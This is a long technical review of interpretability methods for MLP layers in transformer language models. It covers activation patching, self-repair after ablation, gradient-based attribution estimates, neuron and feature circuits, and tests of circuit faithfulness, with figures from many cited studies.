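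Real MLP layers run in sequence, so a later layer can depend on an earlier one. Suppose Q in the redundant pair computes the city from P's output. Noising P then corrupts both layers and lowers the metric by 4, while noising Q still has no effect because P's clean output remains in the stream. The earlier layer looks essential and the later one useless, even though Q's output alone would be enough for the head.

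Like noising, zero and mean ablation can miss an MLP layer's importance when another layer can compensate for its removal. Ablating layers in pairs reveals this redundancy only when it involves two layers. If any one of three layers is enough to preserve performance, the experimenter has to ablate all three to see a drop, and a model with twelve MLP layers has 4,095 possible combinations to test.

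### Restoring runs of adjacent layers

Patching neighbouring layers together is one way to limit the number of combinations. When Meng and colleagues traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 statements. Restoring clean MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, with the peak in the middle layers. Restoring attention outputs at that token recovered only 1.6 points.

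The MLP figure comes from restoring several layers at once. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) explains that researchers usually restore a window of adjacent layers. For example, a window of three centred on layer 15 covers layers 14, 15 and 16. That paper uses a window of five by default, and *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) uses windows of ten in GPT-J.

When each window covers five layers, a peak at layer 15 reflects the layers around it, and layer 15 itself may have no effect. For example, if the effect requires patching layers 13 and 17 together, only the window centred on layer 15 includes both. If only layer 15 matters, all five windows centred on layers 13 to 17 include it, so the plot shows a plateau across those layers.

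Zhang and Nanda tested how much restoring a window of MLP layers together adds to the effects of restoring each layer alone. They restored one MLP layer at a time at the subject's last token, summed these effects over each window, and compared the highest sum in the middle layers with the highest effect of restoring a whole window. When they used noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, as in the original experiment, restoring a whole window gave the higher peak for every window size.

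| Layers restored together | Joint peak relative to the summed single effects |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

The single-layer restorations leave about 43% of the five-layer joint peak unexplained. The single-layer results had only a weak peak, at layer 15.

Zhang and Nanda offer two explanations. The first is that when only layer 15 is restored, layers 16 and 17 still read a partly corrupted stream and may write misleading information back into it, which restoring all three layers prevents. If so, the window mostly removes interference introduced by the corruption. The second is that the layers in a window may jointly do something that none of them can do alone, such as giving the right answer a large boost. This corresponds to the case where the head needs both P and Q, and it would make the window result more informative than the single-layer one.

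Measuring in probability probably also widens the gap. Suppose the right answer starts at 1% and each of two layers raises its logit by 1. Restoring either layer brings the probability to 2.7%, and restoring both brings it to 6.9%. The joint gain is 1.8 times the sum of the single gains, even though the two effects simply add in logits. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda also measured logit difference. Across their combinations of window size, corruption and measure, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects.

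They advise starting with single layers, moving to windows only if the single-layer effects seem small, and reading a window's score as the joint effect of all its layers. That order makes sense for denoising, which gives small single-layer scores when layers must work together. But windows only find layers that work together if those layers are close enough to fit in one window. Two MLP layers that work together but sit twenty apart in GPT-2 XL's 48 would still look unimportant.

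### Direct and total effects

Layers outside the patched set can also change an ablation's result, because they recompute their outputs from the altered stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate the two parts of the change. The total effect of replacing a layer's output m with r is the change in a token's logit when every later block recomputes. The direct effect is the change when all other components keep their original outputs:

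direct effect = w · (r − m) / σ

Here w is the direction in the residual stream that raises the token's logit, and σ is the final normalisation factor, held at its original value. With σ fixed, the logit is a sum of one such term per component, so the total effect is the direct effect of the ablated layer plus all the changes in later components' outputs along w.

The total effect of ablating a layer can be larger or smaller than the direct effect. In the greater-than task, MLP 8 had a modest direct effect and a much larger one through later MLP layers. McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect in general, since an ablation should also disrupt later computation. But in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, they found that the total effect was smaller for most layers and prompts.

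Two toy cases show why a total effect near zero is hard to interpret. Suppose a layer adds x to the answer's logit.

- *Erasure*: a later layer always adds −x. The logit ends at zero whether or not the first layer contributes anything.
- *Self-repair*: a later layer adds nothing while x has its normal value, and supplies that value when x is missing. The logit ends at x either way.

Ablating the first layer leaves the model's answer unchanged in both cases, even though the intact model depends entirely on that layer for its answer under self-repair and gets no help from it under erasure. Measuring the later layer's output in the intact run distinguishes the two, because that output is −x under erasure and zero under self-repair.

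### Compensation by later layers

McGrath and colleagues looked for both patterns on 1,209 factual prompts. In each test, they replaced one attention or MLP layer's output at the last token with its output on 15 other prompts. They measured how much every later layer contributed to the logit of the model's top answer before and after the replacement.

Ablating attention layer 18 on one prompt caused attention layer 20 to contribute more, which made up for part of the loss. Late MLP layers also compensated. Many of them lower the top answer's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less once the ablation had reduced it. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. An attention layer with a direct effect of 2 would therefore show a total effect of about 0.6.

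MLP layers contributed a larger share of the response when the ablated layer was deeper. Attention did most of the compensating after early ablations, but after an ablation at layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from MLP layers erasing less. The response there was also very regular, accounting for 92% of the variance in later layers' changes. These figures all come from ablating attention layers, so they show how MLP layers respond to damage elsewhere but don't measure how well the model compensates for a missing MLP layer.

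Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, can't explain the compensation in this Chinchilla model, which was trained without it. Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout as the cause of the backup heads in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break components even without dropout, which would reward a network for working without them.

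#### Single heads and normalisation

Replacing a whole layer is a large disturbance, so in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads. They used ordinary text instead of factual prompts and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation lowers the head's direct effect by 0.5 but the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

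They found self-repair across several model families, but it was incomplete and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens it more than replaced the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head. Dividing every score by an average correction factor, such as 0.3, would therefore give badly wrong estimates for individual prompts.

Heads in the last layer showed self-repair too, even in models where no later block could respond. The cause is the final normalisation. Let S be the factor that divides the stream in the intact run and S′ the factor after the ablation. The logit then changes by

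Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Removing an output that points the same way as the rest of the stream makes S′ smaller than S, which scales up whatever is left. Take a logit of 15, a head that contributes 0.5, and a ratio S/S′ of just 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, and normalisation alone has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

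Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair. The replacement value also matters. Among the 2% of tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the ratio was above 1 for 91% under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head, zeroing sometimes raised the right answer's logit even though the head had been supporting that answer. The formula should also hold for the last MLP layer.

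Much of the remaining repair came from MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda traced these layers' erasure to a small set of neurons that differed from prompt to prompt. Averaging a late MLP layer's score over many prompts may therefore combine quite different responses.

#### Corrections between neighbouring layers

More recent work finds that later layers partly undo earlier ones even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer (attention block and MLP layer together) adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, a layer's contribution tended to point against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. At that value, if the two contributions have equal length, the second cancels a fifth of the first. Layers further apart showed no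 such opposition.

MLP layers seem to carry out most of the correction. Their outputs opposed those of the preceding MLP layer and attention block, while attention blocks tended to reinforce one another.

Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's contribution up or down. The next layer opposed the contribution more strongly when they doubled it and less strongly when they shrank it, and the relationship was nearly linear. When they removed the contribution entirely (zero ablation of the whole layer), the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the missing contribution, most clearly in early layers. They caution that removal creates states that never occur in normal use, and that the next layer's response to it may be a separate kind of self-repair.

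Both responses make single-layer ablation scores underestimate what a layer writes. The next layer would have cancelled part of what the ablation removes, and it may replace some of the rest. In a linear approximation, the next layer cancels some of the main directions in a contribution almost completely and amplifies others by about half, so scaling all the scores by the same factor would not correct them.

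The pattern is missing from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, possibly because of how they use dropout. Single-layer scores from GPT-2 may therefore not reliably indicate how MLP layers behave in the other families.

### Holding the late layers at their clean values

Later layers can also pass on a disturbance instead of reducing it. The experiment on MLP 0 in *Beyond Importance* measures how much they do. Guo, Du and Chen repeated their swap of MLP 0's output while holding late attention and MLP outputs at the last token to their values from the intact run. Their measure is the share of the squared change in the margin that disappears:

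1 − E[(Y − Y clamped)²] / E[(Y − Y swapped)²]

Across 500 pairs of prompts, holding both the late MLP and late attention layers recovered 0.82 (95% interval 0.77 to 0.86). Late MLP layers alone accounted for 0.57 of this and late attention alone for 0.17, while the remaining 0.08 was attributable to either.

For MLP 0 on this task, the late layers mostly pass the damage from the swap on to the output. If they had mainly repaired it, holding them fixed would have made the damage worse and the share would be negative. But the squared measure makes the recovery look larger than it is. With 0.18 remaining, the typical change in the margin is still 42% of its original size, since √0.18 is about 0.42.

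The 0.57 is a share of MLP 0's swap score of 0.181, so it equals about 0.10 on the scale used for the late MLP layers' own scores. That is still about five times the mean-ablation score of MLP 11, which ranks third among all 24 blocks at 0.020, and every other late MLP layer scores less. Squaring could account for this gap. Three layers that each score 0.020 and always move the margin by the same amount in the same direction would together score 0.18, nine times as much as one layer.

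The result therefore supports the claim that most of MLP 0's effect on this margin depends on later computation, and that late MLP layers are the larger part of that computation. It does not show that these layers can compensate for one another or that any particular one is necessary. It also does not show that they compute the answer themselves, because their clean outputs already reflect MLP 0's clean output, so restoring them also restores whatever MLP 0 had contributed. Replacing the late MLP layers together and comparing the unsquared change with the sum of the changes from replacing each one alone would test for redundancy more directly.

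### Interactions that single-layer patching cannot detect

Two redundant layers and two irrelevant layers both score zero when an experimenter noises them one at a time. It may be impossible to tell these cases apart without a joint intervention, however much single-layer data the experimenter collects. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) works out how general this problem is.

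Suppose an earlier component A feeds a later component B, and the numbers a and b summarise their outputs. Let a₀ be A's clean value, and suppose b depends linearly on a, so that b = ma + c.

1. Patching A moves a, and B recomputes, so b − ma − c stays at zero.
2. Patching B leaves A alone, so a − a₀ stays at zero.
3. The product g = (a − a₀)(b − ma − c) is therefore zero in every single-site experiment.
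4. Any multiple of g can be added to an account of how the two outputs determine the logit difference without changing a single prediction about these experiments. The accounts disagree only once the experimenter patches both components.

Single-site patching leaves a larger share of the possible accounts open as the number of components grows. If an account is a cubic polynomial in the outputs of two components, it has 10 coefficients, and single-site patching can determine at most 7 combinations of them, leaving 30% of the dimensions undetermined. With five components, it can determine at most 16 out of 56, leaving 71.4% undetermined. With twelve, the number of MLP layers in GPT-2 small, it can determine at most 37 out of 455, leaving 92% undetermined.

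These percentages rest on the strong assumptions that one number summarises each output, every connection is linear, and the true account is a polynomial of limited degree. If A instead reaches B through a normalisation step, only terms of degree five or more can go undetected, and for the softmax and gated connections that Kadu and colleagues analyse, no polynomial term can. They don't analyse an MLP layer's own nonlinearity, and they stress that the theorems don't show that a full transformer has undetectable mechanisms.

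Their tests on trained models suggest a milder version of the problem. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single-site patching could in principle distinguish every pair of cubic accounts. But in 171 of those runs, patching both components made the predicted interaction more than ten times as visible, in mean square. All the components were attention blocks, so the size of the advantage for MLP layers remains unknown.

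Kadu and colleagues also propose measuring the interaction itself, using the quantity I from the two-layer example. For two MLP layers this takes four runs:

1. Leave both layers intact.
2. Replace only the later layer's output.
3. Replace the earlier layer's output and hold the later one at its clean value.
4. Replace both.

An ordinary sweep patches one layer at a time and normally lets later layers recompute, so it doesn't test combinations in which both layers' outputs are fixed. In pairs of attention heads from the IOI circuit, the interaction was small, with a median of 2.62% of the later head's typical effect, although in a typical run it reached 17.4% for the most extreme combination of values. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small interaction. The effects of these heads are therefore almost additive when the experimenter fixes both outputs,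 but the test deliberately excludes the earlier head's influence on the later head's output.

### Interventions on nearly all MLP layers

A few experiments instead intervene on nearly every MLP layer together. Besides the IOI knockout, the most informative is a second test by Meng and colleagues. They ran GPT-2 XL on a prompt with a noisy subject and inserted the clean residual stream at one layer of the subject's last token. Normally the later MLP layers at that token would then compute from the clean stream, but in the modified run Meng and colleagues froze every MLP output at that token at its corrupted value.

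With the MLP layers frozen, restoring the stream in the lowest layers lost its effect, while restoring it in higher layers worked about as well as before. Evidently, the clean stream in an early layer helps only if the MLP layers above it can process it, and by the higher layers that processing is complete. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such transition. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* also reports a large gap for GPT-J when the MLP layers are frozen. Because the test doesn't require any single layer to have a large effect, it is better evidence that middle MLP layers matter jointly than the result from any one window. However, it covers only one token and doesn't show how the processing is divided among the layers.

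The pruning test in *Beyond Importance* removes even more. When it keeps only MLP 0 and attention block 9, it zeroes eleven of GPT-2 small's twelve MLP layers at the last token, yet the model retains most of its average logit difference on factual recall. The effect is much milder than that of the IOI knockout, but the task differs, and the MLP layers at all earlier tokens stay intact.

The model retained 78.5% of the logit difference with two blocks in place, 50.2% with the four highest-ranked blocks, two of them MLP layers, and 76.4% with eight. Accuracy rose with each step. The ranking uses squared changes, so it can favour a block that pushes the right answer down, as McGrath and colleagues found many late MLP layers doing. Keeping such a block would lower the average logit difference even if the blocks' effects were purely additive. The added blocks may also depend on others that the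 test had zeroed, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

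## Scoring whole MLP layers, single neurons or learned features

Researchers often rank MLP layers in the same list as single attention heads. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer's two matrices hold 2 × 768 × 3,072 weights, or about 4.7 million. A head has four matrices of 768 × 64, or about 0.2 million weights. Ablating one MLP layer therefore disables as many weights as ablating 24 heads. If an MLP layer outranks every head, its size may be the reason.

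### What a fair comparison would hold equal

An experimenter could compare units with equal numbers of weights. Each neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 weights in its row of U and 768 in its column of V, so 128 neurons have as many weights as one attention head. But there is no natural way to choose which 128 neurons to group, and a group's score depends on its members. *Beyond Importance* ranks MLP layers against whole attention blocks, which avoids the grouping problem and reduces the difference in the number of weights to a factor of two.

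Dividing a layer's score by 24 would not correct for its size, because the squared changes from its parts don't generally sum to the squared change from the whole layer. If a layer consists of 24 equal parts that all push the logit difference the same way, its score is 576 times that of each part. Dividing by 24 works, on average, only if the parts push in random directions.

Size can also mean how many dimensions of the stream a component can change. A head can write only within a 64-dimensional subspace, whereas an MLP layer can change all 768 dimensions. To control for the size of the disturbance, one could add a random vector with the same length as r − m to the stream and check whether the real replacement does more harm. Alternatively, one could compare MLP layers only with each other, but this wouldn't show whether they matter more than heads.

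### Estimating a patch from its gradient

Models have far more neurons than layers, so patching each neuron is impractical. The five models that Li and Subramani tested have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons each. Patching takes one run per neuron per prompt, so covering their six tasks with 1,000 prompts each would take over a billion runs per model.

Attribution patching, the gradient method that AtP* refines, estimates all these effects at once. Let m be a unit's value on the clean prompt, r its replacement, and g the gradient of the score at m. Then

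change in score ≈ g · (r − m)

Two forward runs supply m and r for every unit, and one backward pass supplies every g.

The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate from m to r. Suppose the unit feeds a later neuron whose activation is roughly max(0, s), and the replacement moves s from 1 to −5. The activation falls by 1, but the estimated fall is 6. If the replacement instead moves s from −1 to 5, the activation rises by 5, but the estimated change is zero because small changes in s around −1 don't affect the activation.

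Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the leading error as ½(r − m)ᵀH(r − m), where H holds the second derivatives of the score. Doubling the distance between the replacement r and m doubles the estimate but quadruples this error, so errors should be largest for units that write large vectors. Zhang and Wang measured the median relative error against exact patching, mostly on factual prompts in which they replaced one token at random.

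| Unit | Model | First-order estimate | With second-order correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Output of a whole MLP layer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |
| Neuron before φ | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neuron after φ | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |

The correction takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass. Zhang and Wang attribute most of the first-order error to the network's response downstream of the unit. This must be right for a whole MLP layer, because φ has already acted by the time the layer writes its output, but the explanation is less convincing for neurons. Setting a neuron's input to z′ leaves the model in the same state as setting its activation to φ(z′), so the true effects are identical. The estimates differ only in whether they treat φ as linear, so the gap between 35% and 4% must come mainly from that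 difference. Zhang and Wang report almost no correlation between the score's curvature and that of φ (r = 0.04) as evidence against a local cause, but this comparison leaves out how strongly the score responds to the neuron, which also affects φ's contribution.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) had already reported poor estimates of the effects of connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects.

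#### Averaging the gradient or changing its rules

Integrated gradients replaces g with the average gradient along the straight line from m to r. If only one unit changes, this average gives the exact effect, but each step along the line needs its own run, so the method takes more compute than patching the unit.

EAP-IG, a version that needs less compute, moves the prompt's token embeddings from corrupted to clean in a few steps (Li and Subramani used five) and averages each unit's gradient over those steps, for all units at once. Zhang and Wang point out that because all units change together along this path, a unit's score mixes its own effect with its interactions with the others.

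Relevance patching, or *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), needs only one backward pass. It keeps the product with r − m but calculates g by different rules. It treats the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant. For the activation function φ(s) = s Φ(s), it also treats Φ(s) as a constant, so the rate is Φ(s) instead of the true slope. For a neuron with s = −1, the activation is −0.16. Multiplying s by the true slope gives +0.08, which has the wrong sign, while multiplying it by Φ(s) gives −0.16. Φ(s) is the slope of the line from the origin to the neuron's current point on φ, so the result is exact if the replacement takes s to zero and approximate otherwise.

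In gated MLP layers, which multiply two projections of the same input, RelP also halves the gradient through the product. Otherwise the input would receive credit twice, once through each projection.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with exact patching on 100 IOI prompts, taking replacements from prompts with the two names swapped. The table gives the correlations for MLP outputs.

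| Model | Ordinary gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 |

For attention outputs in GPT-2 small, the ordinary gradient already reached 0.979. It does badly on MLP 0, which works like an extension of the token embedding, so substituting a different name there changes the output a lot.

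A few very large effects can dominate these Pearson correlations. One badly misjudged layer can pull the correlation close to zero, and estimating that layer correctly can push it close to one even if the smaller effects are in the wrong order. The 0.622 for Qwen2-7B also suggests that the rules may work less well in other models.

The ordinary estimate is thus least accurate for whole MLP layers, but it is also least needed there, because patching every MLP layer exactly takes 12 runs per prompt in GPT-2 small and a few dozen in most larger models. Neurons after φ are too numerous to patch one by one, but the estimate is much more accurate for them.

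### Circuits of components and circuits of neurons

Li and Subramani used both EAP-IG and RelP to compare circuits made of heads and whole MLP layers with circuits made of single neurons. Their tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. The models were Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma 2 2B, an instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3-4B. The main results come from this procedure:

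1. On each of 1,000 prompts per task, score every unit against a minimally edited prompt with a different answer.
2. Keep the top 10% of units for that prompt.
3. Define the task's circuit as the units that make the cut on at least half of the prompts.
4. Set the whole circuit to zero and measure the loss of accuracy on 200 new prompts.

#### MLP layers fill the component circuits

MLP layers are only 28 of Llama-3.2-3B's 700 components, but Li and Subramani report that they make up to 41% of its circuits. In the breakdown by task, the share for addition is higher still, at 49% under EAP-IG and 53% under RelP. In the two Gemma models, MLP layers make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits.

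The size of the units being scored may largely determine how much circuits overlap. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP layers and 208 heads, so the top 10% is 24 components. If every MLP layer outscores every head, each prompt's circuit consists of 24 of the 26 MLP layers, and any two such circuits share at least 22. The circuits will then look consistent across prompts and similar across tasks, regardless of what the individual layers do.

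In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them are MLP layers. Some overlap is expected, because each circuit contains between 16 and 28 of the model's 28 MLP layers. But if each task had drawn that many at random, only about three layers would appear in all six circuits, so the tasks do favour the same MLP layers. Li and Subramani suggest that these layers do general work, such as turning tokens into useful representations, but they examined only the three shared attention heads, one of which is an attention sink.

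#### The size-matched control

Removing dozens of components damages a model even if none of them has anything to do with the task. Li and Subramani therefore also ablated a random set from outside the circuit, which they matched to it in number and in its mix of heads and MLP layers. Their measure of necessity is

(accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

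For whole components, it is sometimes impossible to build a control set with as many MLP layers as the circuit. Llama-3.2-3B's EAP-IG circuit for addition contains all 28 MLP layers, which leaves none for the control, and Gemma 2 2B's contains 24 of 26. A control set with fewer MLP layers than the circuit probably does less damage, which makes the circuit look more necessary than it is. RelP selects far fewer MLP layers than EAP-IG in the Gemma models, so this may be one reason why necessity averages 0.56 for EAP-IG component circuits and only 0.11 for RelP ones. Neuron circuits don't have this problem, because even the largest contains less than 4% of the model's neurons. Their necessity averages 0.49 under EAP-IG and 0.50 under RelP.

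#### Ablating another task's circuit

Li and Subramani tested whether a circuit is specific to its task by measuring how much accuracy on the task dropped when they ablated its own circuit, then subtracting the average drop when they ablated the other five tasks' circuits. They call the difference the specificity gap.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
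| Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Component circuits recur from prompt to prompt, but ablating them harms performance on other tasks almost as much as on their own. Neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, but few of the neurons that score highly on one prompt also score highly on most others.

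A gap near zero doesn't show that MLP layers do the same thing in every task. If ablating either of two circuits reduces accuracy to chance, the gap is zero however different the circuits are. Zeroing most of a model's MLP layers could easily have that effect. The RelP results fit this explanation. In the two Gemma models, the RelP circuits contain between 4 and 13 of the 26 MLP layers, and the gap is about 13 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, they contain between 11 and 25 of 28, and the gap is 0.1. With only five models, this evidence is suggestive at best, but the gap may understate how task-specific large component circuits are.

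The neuron circuits also differ in size, but this can't explain their specificity. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for ARC Challenge has about 170 neurons, while those for the other tasks average about 2,600. Ablating the ARC Challenge circuit still removes over half of the model's accuracy on that task, about twice as much as ablating another task's circuit. The comparison is less clear for the question about colours, because that task's own circuit has nearly 6,900 neurons, several times more than the others.

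IOI is the exception, since ablating its neuron circuit leaves accuracy unchanged. A related test of learned features in Gemma 2 2B suggests a reason. Ablating the 256 features that recur across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the top 10% of features for each prompt lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A circuit that keeps only recurring features will therefore miss the ones that select the name.

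When component circuits were split into shared and unshared parts, only addition's unshared part was clearly specific to its task. On average, ablating the components in addition's circuit but not in another task's removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For every other task, ablating the unshared part harmed the other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

#### Mean ablation and the choice of estimate

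Li and Subramani repeated the ablations with means instead of zeros. They averaged each unit's value at each position over the task's corrupted prompts, which preserves the question's format. For component circuits, accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97. For neuron circuits, they correlated at 0.86 under EAP-IG and 0.80 under RelP, and the gaps grew somewhat. The contrast between components and neurons therefore doesn't depend on the choice of zero or mean ablation, at least when a whole circuit is ablated at once.

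The choice of gradient estimate makes a larger difference. On the same prompt, EAP-IG and RelP scores of components have an average rank correlation of only 0.36. For one task, the two methods' circuits overlap by 0.23, measured as shared components divided by all components in either circuit. Under EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.56, so switching the estimate changes a component circuit more than switching the task does. Exact patching of the 26 to 36 MLP layers in these models would show which estimate ranks them better, and would take a few dozen runs per prompt.

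### Hidden neurons and output coordinates

Studies that report scores for "MLP neurons" may mean either the values between the layer's two matrices or the coordinates of the vector that the layer adds to the stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and not "has". They scored the units on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones, replaced the rest with their means, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. Circuits of hidden neurons needed about a hundredth as many units as circuits of output coordinates to perform equally well. With RelP scores, about 200 neurons were nearly enough to reproduce the model's behaviour. (Each neuron counts separately at each token position.)

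The formula for an MLP layer suggests why. Output coordinate k is the sum of aᵢvᵢₖ over all neurons. If a neuron responds to plural subjects, its activation is one of 14,336 numbers in this model, but its effect on the output is spread over all 4,096 coordinates. Arora and colleagues point out that φ acts on each hidden neuron separately, which encourages the model's computations to align with individual neurons. Nothing comparable encourages them to align with individual output coordinates.

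The choice of unit also changes which MLP layers seem to matter. The highest-scoring output coordinates are mostly in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring hidden neurons are spread much more evenly through the network. An experimenter who scored output coordinates might conclude that only the final MLP layers take part in subject-verb agreement.

Li and Subramani found that few neurons recur across prompts, which seems to conflict with a circuit of 200 neurons. Part of the explanation may be that they kept the top 10% of neurons on each prompt, or about 24,000 in Gemma 2 2B. A few hundred neurons could account for most of the effect on every prompt and still be a small share of that list. But recurrence stayed low when they kept only the top 1%, so the length of the list can't be the whole explanation. The difference in tasks may also matter, since the agreement sentences follow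 fixed templates in which each position has the same role.

Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state for most questions. A score for the whole layer would combine this neuron's effect with the effects of thousands of others.

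### Learned features

Researchers can also divide a model's activity into learned features, which they find by training a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder reconstructs a vector from inside the model using only a few active features at a time.

Li and Subramani repeated their experiments on Gemma 2 2B with 425,984 such features. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits, with average gaps of 28.3% of intact accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits recurred somewhat more across prompts (17.3%, against 9.4% for neuron circuits), but most of the difference came from addition. Larger sets of features gave no improvement.

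The average feature circuit had 226 features, while the average neuron circuit had 2,242 neurons. Much of that difference comes from the cutoffs. The top 10% of neurons is 10% of all 239,616, but the top 10% of features is 10% of those whose activity differs between the two prompts, which is roughly 1,100 to 3,100 features. The experiment shows that ablating a tenth as many features can do similar damage, but it doesn't show that a neuron circuit has to be ten times larger.

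In earlier work on the small model Pythia-70M, about 100 features accounted for most of the performance on subject-verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found the same pattern with RelP. Arora and colleagues argue that such comparisons had treated the coordinates of MLP outputs as the neurons. In their tests, circuits of hidden neurons scored with RelP were about as small as circuits of features from MLP outputs, and the neuron circuits needed no additional training.

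An autoencoder never reconstructs its input perfectly, so feature scores also leave out whatever it misses. In Gemma 2 2B, the missing part ranged from 6% of the variance at the first layer to 53% at layer 22. Li and Subramani added this remainder back and held it fixed while they ablated features, so any information in it survived every ablation. Low feature scores may therefore mean that the relevant information was in the remainder.

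Their features also describe the residual stream after each layer, which combines that layer's MLP output with everything earlier blocks added. Ablating one of these features removes a concept from the stream without showing which block added it. To measure an MLP layer's own importance, an experimenter needs to ablate either the layer's hidden neurons or features trained on its output.

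## Testing a circuit by ablating everything outside it

The highest-scoring heads, layers or neurons make up a candidate circuit, but their separate scores don't show that they can do the task together. The usual check reverses the ablation. The experimenter leaves the circuit running, overwrites everything outside it, and compares the result with the intact model. A common measure of faithfulness is the share of the logit difference that survives:

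LD with everything outside the circuit ablated / LD of the intact model

At 100%, the isolated circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the whole model does.

Another test runs the model on a corrupted prompt and restores clean values only in the circuit. Miller and colleagues point out that clean information can then leave the circuit and reach the answer through other components. For instance, an MLP layer outside the circuit would compute its output from a partly clean residual stream, so the circuit's measured effect would include that layer's contribution. Overwriting the outside components with corrupted values prevents this.

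### Why the replacement value matters more

Ablating one MLP layer changes one output at each position, while isolating a circuit can change hundreds. Suppose n outputs outside the circuit contribute to the logit difference independently, each with mean m and standard deviation s. In the linear case, the average squared change is

n s² under mean ablation

n s² + n² m² under zero ablation

The constant parts of the outputs add up, whereas the parts that vary between prompts partly cancel. With m = 0.1 and s = 0.5, ablating a single output gives 0.25 with the mean and 0.26 with zero, so the choice hardly matters. Ablating 200 outputs gives 50 with the mean and 450 with zero.

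Resampled values cause a different problem when they all come from one donor prompt, because they all favour the same wrong answer. Suppose the circuit adds 5 to the right answer's lead over the donor prompt's answer, and each of 200 outputs outside the circuit adds 0.05 in favour of the answer to the prompt it comes from. The intact lead is 15. Replacing one outside output with its donor value lowers the lead only to 14.9. Replacing all 200 with a mean that favours neither answer lowers it to 5, and the model still answers correctly. Replacing all 200 with donor values lowers it to −5, and the model gives the donor prompt's answer.

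### The MLP layers in the IOI test

The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues consists of 26 attention heads at specified token positions, which make up 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position. To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the other head outputs with means over prompts that contain three unrelated names, averaging within each template to keep the grammar intact. Ordinary IOI prompts always repeat one name, so means over those would have preserved the fact that a name repeats. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which gives the often-quoted faithfulness of 87%.

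"Interpretability in the Wild" defines a general test of a circuit that overwrites every node outside it, but the paper applies the test only to attention heads and leaves all twelve MLP layers computing from the altered residual stream. The search for the circuit also left the MLP layers running. To measure a head's direct effect on another head or on the logits, the researchers froze the remaining heads and let the MLP layers recompute, so a "direct" effect includes anything that MLP layers do with the head's output along the way.

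The 87% is thus a score for 26 heads and twelve MLP layers together. It would be the same whether the MLP layers contributed half of that performance or none of it, so it can't show that they are unimportant.

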